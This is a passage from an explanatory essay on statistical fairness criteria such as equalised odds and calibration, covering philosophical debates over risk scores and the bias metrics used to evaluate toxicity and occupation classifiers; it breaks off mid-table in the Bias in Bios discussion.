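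Castro (2019), in *What's Wrong with Machine Bias*, asks how a risk score can wrong people when the evidence supports its judgments. An answer should not imply that every statistical inference about people is wrongful. Perhaps courts should demand more evidence before burdening members of a group that has already suffered discrimination. This would explain why unequal error rates seem worse when the disadvantaged group has the higher false positive rate. But it is an argument for a higher threshold for that group, and the right threshold may not equalise the error rates.

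### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show that fairness does not require equal error rates by describing an obviously fair predictor that lacks them. People are randomly given biased coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reports the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Even if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the predictor's error rates can differ between the rooms.

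| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| FNR | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could do better. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including equal error rates, equal precision and demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. The rooms have equal base rates, but their error rates differ because Room A has more clear-cut cases.

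A single fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion, but Hedden allows that a violation can still be evidence of unfairness. He also thinks that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

A defender of equalised odds could reply that the gap between the rooms is an accident. If we randomly assigned the same people to rooms again, both rooms would have the same expected error rate, and with many thousands of people the actual rates would almost certainly be close. Hedden states his criteria in terms of expected rates, but he calculates them after everyone has a room. The defender could instead require equal expected rates before anyone has a room, which the coin predictor satisfies. The racial gap in Broward County was not an accident of this kind.

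Another reply uses Grant's version of the criterion. If predictions are judged by whether a coin tends to land heads, the predictor is right about every coin, so its error rates are zero in both rooms.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises an objection she made with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The label on a coin is information about that coin, while a defendant's risk score comes from data on other people who resemble him. Hertweck and her colleagues consider this difference morally important, so fairness might require a criterion for people that it does not require for coins. This weakens Hedden's argument but does not by itself show that people are owed equal error rates.

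Hedden also acknowledges that race, unlike the rooms in his example, has been a basis for oppression and affects how people live. He answers by varying the example so that the people are real defendants, some of whom have criminal records because of injustice. If we sent them to two rooms at random, a calibrated score could still have different error rates in each room without being unfair to anyone because of their room, and the injustice would lie in how people got their records.

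Seth Lazar and Jake Stone would reject this separation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. In their view, using such a model reinforces the injustice that made it less accurate. Since their objection depends on what has happened to actual groups, an example with arbitrary rooms cannot refute it. It also gives only limited support to equalised odds, because making predictions worse for the advantaged group would not satisfy them.

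Hedden's disagreement with Hardt and colleagues is more philosophical than practical. He compares a fair predictor in an unfair society to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Hedden similarly suggests keeping the prediction and changing how people use it, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. Hardt and colleagues would often equalise error rates in the same way, although Hedden describes this as changing the decision, not the algorithm.

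### Does the context decide?

Lily Hu, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, disputes the usual argument for calibration, that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups, so a score calibrated for Black and white defendants can still mean different things for younger and older ones. Only a perfect score would be calibrated for every possible group.

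In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. He is therefore open in principle to correcting unequal false positive rates. In *Just Machines*, Castro finds neither calibration nor equal error rates a satisfactory measure of fairness.

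Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, are more pluralist. They describe one case in which a lack of calibration is discriminatory and another in which it is not, and conclude that neither case supports a general rule. The same caution seems to apply to many of the arguments above, which rely on a single example. But pluralism also lets a company test its product against several criteria and then announce that the one it passed was appropriate. To prevent this, whoever chooses the criterion should explain the choice before seeing the results, by saying what each error does and to whom.

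Hardt and colleagues similarly see their own criterion as a way to find problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

### What the arguments depend on

The case for equal error rates is strongest when four conditions hold:

- The label records what entitles someone to the decision.
- A wrong prediction harms the person it is about.
- The same mistake does about as much harm in each group.
- The groups are ones between which a difference matters morally.

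In medical screening, the label usually records an entitlement. Someone who already has cancer when the doctor makes the decision has a claim to have it found. Some tumours would never cause trouble, though, and finding them does the patient no good. The label is less satisfactory in lending, because a borrower may default through bad luck. Still, a bank that lends to reliable borrowers has no obvious excuse for refusing them more often in one group than in another.

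The case for equal error rates applies only partly to bail. A person who would commit no crime has a strong claim to release, which supports equal false positive rates. But it is doubtful whether someone who will reoffend deserves detention now for a crime he hasn't committed. Long finds it plausible that even correct detentions violate defendants' rights. If he is right, equal true positive rates would only mean that the court violates the rights of future offenders equally often in each group.

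Screening also fits the condition about harm, since a missed tumour and an unnecessary biopsy both harm the patient. In lending, a reliable borrower who is refused a loan is clearly worse off. Someone who gets a loan and defaults has had the money but may end up with debts and a bad credit record, and the lender bears much of the loss. This is a reason to require only equal opportunity in lending.

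In bail cases, only false positives harm the defendant. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, also by Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that a false negative is good for the offender. ProPublica's finding that 48 per cent of white reoffenders had received a low-risk rating therefore describes an advantage for them and a possible harm to their victims.

Whether a false positive harms someone also depends on how the score is used. Long imagines officials using COMPAS to give money to people who are likely to be arrested again. A false positive would then benefit the person, and at the rates ProPublica found, Black defendants would benefit more often than white defendants. To equalise the false positive rates, the officials would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants, and some Black defendants would miss out on money that white defendants with the same risk received.

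Equal error rates also lose much of their appeal if errors harm one group more than another. Suppose an unnecessary detention does twice as much harm in one group, perhaps because its members are more likely to lose their jobs. At an FPR of 20 per cent in both groups, a harmless person in that group faces twice the expected harm of a harmless person in the other. Long's approach would not require a single threshold here either. If a wrongful detention and a wrongful release are equally bad in the other group, the best threshold is 50 per cent for that group and 67 per cent for the group that detention harms more. Long thinks such a difference may well exist between Black and white defendants. Similarly, a refused loan is worse for someone whose family cannot help, and a missed diagnosis is worse for someone who rarely sees a doctor. To equalise the burden of errors, one would have to measure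 these harms, which a confusion matrix leaves out.

Whether unequal error rates seem unfair also depends on which groups are compared. Cancer is more common in older people, so a screening programme that uses one threshold for everyone will tend to give healthy older people more false alarms than healthy younger people. Few would call this discrimination against the old. Long notes that men and women differ far more in their rearrest rates than any two races do, yet the dispute over COMPAS was about race. Hellman's argument can explain this, because past discrimination gives us particular reason to suspect bad data or compounded injustice when the groups are racial. The same reason applies to Black borrowers in the United States, though not to left-handed borrowers.

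Even when equalised odds is applied to the right categories, error rates can differ between their subgroups. Suppose a score has an FPR of 30 per cent for Black men and white women, and 10 per cent for Black women and white men. If each subgroup has the same number of harmless people, the FPR is 20 per cent for each race and for each sex. Equalised odds could then hold for race and for sex separately, even though Black men face three times the FPR of white men.

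Judging fairness also requires deciding whether to count people the classifier never scores. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a risk tool by whether it does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including people who might otherwise become victims of crime. Hellman objects with the example of an exam that gives a C to 22 of 38 well-prepared men but to only 6 of 66 well-prepared women. The low grades might help unprepared men who did not take the exam, by reducing competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. Huq's approach may still be the right way to decide whether a tool does more good than harm, but that is a different question from whether the tool treats defendants fairly.

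### Selection rates in American law

American discrimination law has traditionally compared selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who are selected, rather than error rates. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a hiring test can be unlawful even if the employer did not mean to discriminate. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule* as a rule of thumb for finding such cases. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a version of demographic parity with some tolerance, and it counts all applicants, qualified or not.

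The employer who accepted 45 per cent of blue applicants and 24 per cent of green ones would fail this test, with a ratio of 53 per cent, although the classifier satisfied equalised odds. With the same error rates, the employer would pass only if at least 37 per cent of the green applicants were qualified. By contrast, an employer who accepted 40 qualified blue applicants and 40 unqualified green ones would pass with a ratio of 100 per cent. Failing the test does not by itself make hiring unlawful, because the employer can try to show that the selection method is related to the job. Qualifications therefore enter the legal argument later, whereas equalised odds takes them into account from the start.

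The law also limits how a public body can equalise error rates. Hellman concludes that using a different cut-off for each race is *disparate treatment*, which American courts allow a government only for very strong reasons. But she thinks an algorithm may be able to use race to decide which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. On her reading, a court system would have more legal freedom to improve the accuracy of its predictions than to adopt the race-specific cut-offs that post-processing may require.

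## How did toxicity research turn the criterion into metrics for text?

Comparing error rates between groups of people requires knowing who belongs to which group. A website that uses a classifier to find abusive comments rarely knows its commenters' race, religion or sexual orientation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion, avoided this problem by grouping the comments instead of the people.

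When toxicity research applies equalised odds, the protected attribute is whether a text contains a particular *identity term*, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The label is whether human raters judged the text *toxic*, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier marks as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses.

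### Grouping texts instead of people

Dixon and colleagues had noticed that their early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Perspective API, Jigsaw's public service for scoring comments, had the same fault. It gave "I am a lesbian" a score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2, according to a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The fault mattered well beyond Jigsaw because the service is the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

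Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to their training data, which came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" occurred in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the test data, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier trained on few harmless uses of a word can make fewer training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse.

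The way researchers collect data can strengthen such associations. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that harmful posts make up no more than 3 per cent of tweets. Researchers therefore often search for keywords and topics they expect to attract abuse, and these words look more toxic in the data than they are in ordinary use.

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw began with the idea, adapted from Hardt and colleagues, that a biased model performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They then replaced the groups with comments about those groups, and finally with comments containing particular terms. This made the test much easier to run, but the groups it compares no longer match the people one might want to protect. The group "gay" includes a stranger's comment that uses the word to insult a gay man, but not that man's own comment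 about cycling.

It is also harder to say whom an error harms, because a comment has an author, often a subject, and usually many readers. If a site deletes "I am a gay man", the author loses his comment and readers lose the chance to hear from him. Leaving up an insult against gay people benefits its author but harms the people he insulted and the readers who see it.

Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020), a blog post about the training technique described earlier, says that a classifier should not wrongly remove safe comments *from* one group more often than another, or miss toxic comments *against* one group more often than another. Equal false positive rates protect authors, and equal false negative rates protect targets. Grouping by identity term uses the same set of texts to approximate both authors and targets, although they may be different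 people.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish *unintended bias*, a property of the model, from unfairness, which depends on how someone uses the model. Suppose a model gives high toxicity scores to every comment containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, it will make gay people's lives harder to discuss. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" will appear sooner and other commenters may have to wait. If the moderators publish the whole batch at once, the same bias may harm no commenter. Measuring the model alone cannot distinguish these cases.

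### Adding up the gaps

Fairness tests in lending or bail usually compare a handful of groups, but a list of identity terms can be long. Dixon and colleagues summarised the variation across terms with two *equality differences*:

- false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|
- false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the rates for the whole test set, FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates for texts containing the term *t*, and each sum runs over all the terms. Suppose there are four terms with 100 harmless sentences each. A classifier wrongly flags 34 of the sentences containing "gay" and 2 for each of the other terms, so the overall FPR is 10 per cent. "Gay" adds 0.24 to the sum and the other terms add 0.08 each, so the false positive equality difference is 0.48.

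When every text contains exactly one of the terms, both sums are zero if and only if the classifier satisfies equalised odds across the terms. Sums above zero are harder to interpret because they don't show the direction of each gap and they grow with the number of terms.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and wrote sentence templates with a blank for a term. For instance, they labelled "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" as non-toxic and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" as toxic. Filling in the templates gave them about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since each term goes into the same templates, a difference in error rates between terms must come from how the classifier treats the terms. However, few real comments are as simple as these sentences.

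They then trained three kinds of model, all convolutional neural networks. The baseline used 127,820 talk-page comments as training data. For the bias-mitigated model, they added 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles containing the terms most over-represented in toxic comments. These additions brought the toxic share of texts containing each term into line with that of the whole dataset, separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short. The researchers assumed that encyclopedia articles are not toxic, and when they checked 1,000 texts, 99.5 per cent were non-toxic. For the control model, they instead added 4,620 randomly chosen article texts to test whether extra data alone would help.

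They trained each kind of model ten times, because training partly depends on chance. For each model, they chose the threshold at which its FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary talk-page comments, then applied that threshold to the template sentences.

| Equality difference | Baseline | Control | Bias-mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

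The targeted texts reduced the false positive figure by 29 per cent, and the random ones did not reduce it. The false negative figure, which measures variation in missed abuse, also fell, by 16 per cent, even though adding only harmless examples could have taught the model to overlook abuse containing these terms. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The AUC, here the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, averaged 0.960 for the baseline and 0.959 for the bias-mitigated model.

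However, the sums in the table are too large to describe a single model. The paper's charts show 50 terms. The most uneven model possible would flag every harmless sentence for 25 of them and none for the other 25. Its overall FPR would be 0.5 and each term would contribute 0.5, so the sum would be 25.

The published figures therefore appear to add up all ten runs, although the paper does not say so. Google's *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018), a notebook by the same researchers, gives some indirect support for this reading, because it groups repeated runs of a model into a "family" and calculates one equality difference for each family. If so, dividing by ten gives a false positive sum of about 7.4 for the baseline and 5.3 for the bias-mitigated model. On average, a term's FPR was then about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the correction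 and still about 11 points away after it.

### Pinned AUC and its failure

An equality difference describes a classifier at one threshold, but Perspective returned a score, and each website decided how to use it. One site might hide comments above 0.9, another might send everything above 0.6 to a moderator, and a third might only sort comments by score. Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure of bias that covered all these uses.

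They showed with simulated data that the obvious metric, a separate AUC for each identity term, can miss a clear bias. Their hypothetical model gives much higher scores to comments containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not they are toxic. It ranks comments well within each of the three groups, with an AUC of 0.93, but badly across groups, because many harmless comments containing "short" score higher than toxic comments containing the other two terms. Separate ROC curves, described earlier, can miss the same bias.

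*Pinned AUC* was meant to expose such shifts. A term's pinned AUC is the AUC on a mixture of comments containing the term and an equal number of comments sampled from the whole data set. In the simulation it was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two terms, so it correctly identified the group with the problem.

Two years later, the same team gave up the metric. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that pinned AUC changes with the proportion of toxic comments in a group even when the model stays the same. When they randomly removed half of the non-toxic template sentences containing "gay", the original Perspective model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which looked like a reduction in bias.

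This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. Each compares harmless comments from either the group or the general sample with toxic comments from either source, and is weighted by its number of pairs. When half of the group's comments are toxic, as in the template set, each AUC gets a quarter of the weight. Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences leaves 757 toxic and about 379 harmless ones. Only about 17 per cent of the pairs then match a harmless "gay" sentence with a toxic sentence from the general sample, and these were the pairs that the model got wrong.

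This is a serious defect because real groups are rarely balanced. A group that attracts a lot of abuse has relatively few harmless comments, so its pinned AUC tends to understate the kind of bias that Jigsaw was trying to find.

### Five metrics in place of one

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reported the parts separately in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The *background* here means all comments that do not mention the group.

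- *Subgroup AUC* compares harmless and toxic comments that both mention the group. If it is low, the model cannot tell them apart.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments from the background. If it is low, the model is likely to produce false positives for the group.
- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments from the background. If it is low, the model is likely to miss abuse against the group.

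Each AUC covers only one kind of pair, so removing some of a group's harmless comments at random does not systematically change it.

The two remaining metrics compare comments that have the same label, and so are closer to equalised odds. They are called *average equality gaps*:

- positive gap = ½ − P(a toxic background comment outscores a toxic comment that mentions the group)
- negative gap = ½ − P(a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment that mentions the group)

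Both range from −0.5 to 0.5. A positive value means that comments about the group tend to get higher scores than background comments with the same label. (The paper also defines the positive gap as an area between two curves and calls the definitions equivalent, but as written the area has the opposite sign. The published results follow the version given here.)

Borkan and colleagues tried the metrics on simulated scores with known faults:

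| How the group's scores differ from the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless scores overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
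| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

When comments about the group score slightly higher than others, only the average equality gaps clearly show the difference. The AUCs stay near 1 because a single well-chosen threshold can still separate almost all toxic comments from harmless ones, both in comments about the group and in the rest. But a site may use a lower threshold, and it could then wrongly flag a much larger share of harmless comments about the group than of other harmless comments.

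When the group's scores are more spread out but do not overlap, none of the five metrics detects a difference. Borkan and colleagues say that whether this counts as harmful bias depends on the application.

They also prove two theorems that connect the positive gap to equal opportunity, which here means that the classifier catches the same share of toxic comments (the TPR) in the group and in the background. If equal opportunity holds at every threshold, the gap is zero. But a gap of zero guarantees only that the TPRs match at *some* threshold between 0 and 1. The TPRs must match somewhere because the average difference could not be zero if the group's TPR were higher than the background's at every threshold.

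Suppose the scores of toxic comments about a group are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and those of toxic background comments from 0.7 to 0.8. The positive gap is zero, and at a threshold of 0.75 the classifier catches half of the toxic comments in each set. But at 0.6 it catches 80 per cent of those about the group and all of the background ones, and at 0.9 it catches 20 per cent of those about the group and none of the background ones. A negative gap of zero similarly guarantees that false positive rates match at some threshold, but it may be a different one. Both gaps can therefore be zero without the classifier satisfying equalised odds at any useful threshold.

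### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the new metrics to compare the original Perspective model with its sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples, as in the Wikipedia experiment. On the template sentences, the results for the worst-affected terms were:

| Term | BPSN AUC, original | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative gap, original | Negative gap, sixth version |
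|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than guessing. More often than not, the original model rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than an insult aimed at another group. The model still separated harmless from toxic sentences containing "homosexual", with a subgroup AUC of 0.98, so almost all of the problem came from shifted scores.

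The sixth version made far fewer of these mistakes, but the negative gap for "gay" hardly changed. It was 0.47, which means that a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than about 97 per cent of harmless sentences containing other terms. Both results can be true because the gap depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless "gay" sentences fall from 0.8 to 0.3 while other harmless sentences are at 0.1, very few of the "gay" sentences will outrank an insult, but they will still score above nearly all the other harmless sentences.

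Templates test only the words that someone puts into them, so Borkan and colleagues also released about 1.8 million real comments from online forums, which human raters had labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which identities the comment referred to. These labels capture references such as "same-sex marriage", which contain no term from the list. The data also confirm that groups differ in how much abuse they attract. Raters judged 8 per cent of all comments toxic, but 28 per cent of those that referred to homosexuality and 14 per cent of those that referred to women.

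Both versions of Perspective performed worse on these comments than on the templates, and both tended to score harmless comments about identity too high. This tendency was strongest for groups that people often attack online, including Black, Jewish and gay people. The sixth version did better on comments of fewer than 100 characters, which Jigsaw's extra training data had mainly targeted, but performance across comments of all lengths changed much less. Even on short comments, it did no better with references to Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. This method seems to correct mostly the associations that its designers already know about.

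Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found biases in Perspective that Western lists of terms would miss. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while the same sentence with "Californian" scored 0.17. Perspective also underrated some offensive language, giving a common Hindi obscenity 0.10 in a sentence where its English equivalent scored 0.97. To find such words, the researchers identified terms that were unusually frequent in tweets Perspective rated toxic in each of seven countries, then substituted them for "person" in 33 template sentences. In India, one cluster of words that raised the score, including "Muslim" and "feminist", was no more offensive to local raters than words that left the score almost unchanged.

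Researchers have since applied the three AUCs to newer models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses them on quantized language models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. Like *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, it uses a generalised mean to combine each metric's results for all identities into one figure. This makes models easier to compare, but it hides which group a model treats badly, the kind of information that Borkan and colleagues had proposed several metrics to reveal.

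### Better rankings, worse decisions

A website that deletes comments still has to choose a threshold, and better ranking may not lead to better decisions at that threshold. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested this on 200,000 of the comments Jigsaw had released. He trained DistilBERT, a small language model, in the ordinary way, and then again with more weight on examples from rare combinations of identity and label.

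Reweighting raised the BPSN AUC for all eight identities he examined. The error gap in the table is the share of wrong predictions among comments mentioning the group minus the share among background comments, both at a threshold of 0.5.

| Comments mentioning | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Error gap, ordinary | Error gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
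| Black people | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Muslims | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The gap narrowed for Muslims and for gay and lesbian people but widened for Black and white people. The test data had only 146 comments mentioning Black people, so six points correspond to about nine comments, and chance may explain part of the change. The way reweighting shifted the scores may also explain part of it. Most harmless comments about white people scored lower, which improves the ranking, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5 to 10.4 per cent. A site that automatically deleted comments above 0.9 would have removed about twenty times as many of these harmless comments. BNSP AUC also fell for every identity with enough data to measure it, from 0.95 to 0.83 for white people, so some of the additional errors may be missed abuse.

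Surana also tried a separate threshold for each identity on the ordinary model, much as in Hardt and colleagues' method. This is easier for text than for lending, because the group is visible in the comment, so the site needs no information about the author. The gap for white people shrank by only 0.002, and the gap for Muslims grew by 0.019. According to Surana, a few harmless comments scored as high as truly toxic ones, and no threshold can separate comments with the same score.

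### Which harmless comments?

An FPR is an average over harmless comments, so it depends on which harmless comments the evaluators collect. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, encountered this problem at Google with a classifier that checks whether content breaks the rules of an unnamed product. The groups here consist of users, a small number of whom had volunteered their demographic details. The researchers focused on false positives because these lead to action against users who have done nothing wrong.

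When content was first sampled in proportion to how much people used it, the false positive rate for one group of users was 5.3 times that for everyone else, and for another group it was 2.18 times as high. But the groups also used the product for different purposes, and other ways of sampling gave significantly different results. The problem of inframarginality also arises here, because one group had more content that human raters considered acceptable but close to breaking the rules, and any classifier is more likely to make mistakes on such content.

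Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of clearly harmless posts and 30 per cent of borderline harmless ones, whoever wrote them. If 10 per cent of most users' harmless posts are borderline, their false positive rate (FPR) is 4.8 per cent. In a group where 40 per cent are borderline, it is 13.2 per cent. If evaluators instead sampled equal numbers of clear and borderline harmless posts from each group, the same classifier would have an FPR of 16 per cent for both.

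Beutel and colleagues responded with *conditional equality of opportunity*, which compares only posts that share some further feature D:

- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0, D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1, D = d), for every value d

In the example, D is whether a post is borderline, and the classifier satisfies the condition. They call this equal *opportunity*, although it equalises FPRs, because the advantage is having a harmless post left alone. A weighted average of the gaps at each value of D gives a single figure. The weights can be equal, or they can match the mix of posts in the group of concern, which better reflects what its members experience.

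The result depends heavily on the choice of D. Beutel and colleagues considered defining D as a person's purpose in using the product, but a classifier could then pass despite making many mistakes on a use that one group particularly likes. They chose the average score from human raters, as a measure of each post's difficulty. When they later compare the original models with improved ones, the original ratios are given as 2.62 and 1.76 instead of 5.3 and 2.18. They do not explain the change, but the lower figures are probably conditional on D. If so, difficulty accounts for much of the gap, but harmless posts from these groups still led to action more often than other harmless posts of similar difficulty.

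Most of the remaining gap proved avoidable. Replacing the first group's linear model with a small neural network cut the ratio from 2.62 to 1.44. A training penalty on the correlation between group and prediction among harmless posts cut it to 1.05. For the second group, penalties for both groups brought the ratio down to 1.11 but did not lower the group's own FPR, so this was another case of levelling down, in which everyone else's FPR must have risen.

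Templates place each term in the same sentences, so the cases are equally hard for every term. Real comments about different groups may differ in difficulty, so part of the larger bias that Borkan and colleagues found in them may reflect harder cases rather than a prejudiced classifier. Conditioning on raters' scores would help to separate these explanations, but only if the raters are fair, as Beutel and colleagues assume. If raters are quicker to see a problem in one group's posts, they will score its harmless posts as borderline, and the conditional comparison will fail to detect a classifier that has learned the same prejudice.

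## How is it measured with many classes and in other language tasks?

A toxicity classifier chooses between two labels, so when it is wrong there is only one other answer it can have given. A program that guesses someone's occupation from a biography can be wrong in many ways, and equalised odds has to cover all of them. For every true class *y* and every predicted class *z*, the rate

P(Ŷ = *z* | Y = *y*, A)

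must be the same in every group. This follows from Hardt and colleagues' definition, in which the prediction is independent of the group given the label. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, call it *multiclass equalised odds*. It requires the groups' entire confusion matrices to match, once each count is divided by the number of people in that true class.

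### Where the mistakes go

Suppose an occupation classifier makes these predictions about surgeons:

| Predicted occupation | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 70% | 70% |
| Physician | 5% | 25% |
| Nurse | 25% | 5% |

The TPR, here the share of surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons, is equal for men and women. But a recruiter who searched for surgeons and physicians would find 95 per cent of the men and only 75 per cent of the women. This could not happen with two classes, because members of each class can be misclassified in only one way, so equal TPRs for both classes amount to equalised odds. When there are three or more classes, groups with equal TPRs can still differ in which wrong classes their members are assigned to.

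Sabato and colleagues reject a criterion based on TPRs alone because it can matter to a patient which wrong diagnosis he gets. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, think the right criterion depends on the application. If a model predicts how many years will pass before someone reoffends, answering "three" is a worse mistake when the truth is "one" than when it is "two", so the rate of each type of error should match across groups. But if a college is sorting students it has already admitted into ordinary places, scholarships and an honours programme, all the outcomes are good, so they would accept equal TPRs, which they call multiclass equal opportunity. That example is not clear-cut, because a student who deserved the honours programme may care a good deal about which of the other outcomes she got.

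Most studies of language classifiers check only the TPRs, and one likely reason is that checking every error rate requires much more data. With 28 occupations, each group has 28 TPRs but 756 error rates, many of them based on a handful of people. Combining everyone in the other 27 occupations gives a single FPR for each occupation, but this FPR can differ between groups even when equalised odds holds exactly. Suppose a classifier mistakes 10 per cent of physicians and 1 per cent of nurses for surgeons, whatever their gender. If the women who are not surgeons are 80 per cent nurses and 20 per cent physicians, and the men are the reverse, the FPR for "surgeon" is 2.8 per cent for women and 8.2 per cent for men.

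Researchers measure violations in several ways. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) sets a single limit on the gap for every pair of true and predicted classes. Sabato and colleagues instead calculate the smallest share of people whom the classifier must be treating differently from some common baseline. For the surgeons above, this share is 20 per cent. The classifier could be treating the other 80 per cent of each gender alike, labelling seven-eighths of them correctly and dividing the rest equally between "physician" and "nurse". It would then label all the remaining women "nurse" and all the remaining men "physician".

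Putzel and Lee also extended Hardt and colleagues' post-processing to many classes and tried it on 117 synthetic data sets with three classes and 1,000 people each. When they minimised the total number of errors, 30 per cent of the solutions stopped predicting at least one class, much as the two-class method sometimes rejects everyone. Giving rare combinations of class and group more weight reduced that share to 0.2 per cent but also lowered accuracy.

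### Bias in Bios

The best-known study of TPR gaps across many classes is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). Recruiters often search the web for candidates and have to work out what each person does for a living. *Bias in Bios* tested whether a classifier that could do this for them would identify men's and women's occupations equally well.

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. This gave them 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took the occupation label from each biography's opening sentence and gave the classifier only the rest of the text. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the data include only men and women.

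They trained classifiers on three representations of the text. A *bag-of-words* records which words occur in a biography and ignores their order. *Word embeddings* are lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word, and the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the words in a biography. The third representation came from a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order. They trained each classifier once on the full text and once after deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

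For each occupation *y*, the gap for women is

Gap(*y*) = P(Ŷ = *y* | Y = *y*, A = female) − P(Ŷ = *y* | Y = *y*, A = male).

It is negative if the classifier recognises women in that occupation less often than men. De-Arteaga and colleagues then calculated how strongly the gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation:

| Representation | With names and pronouns | Without |
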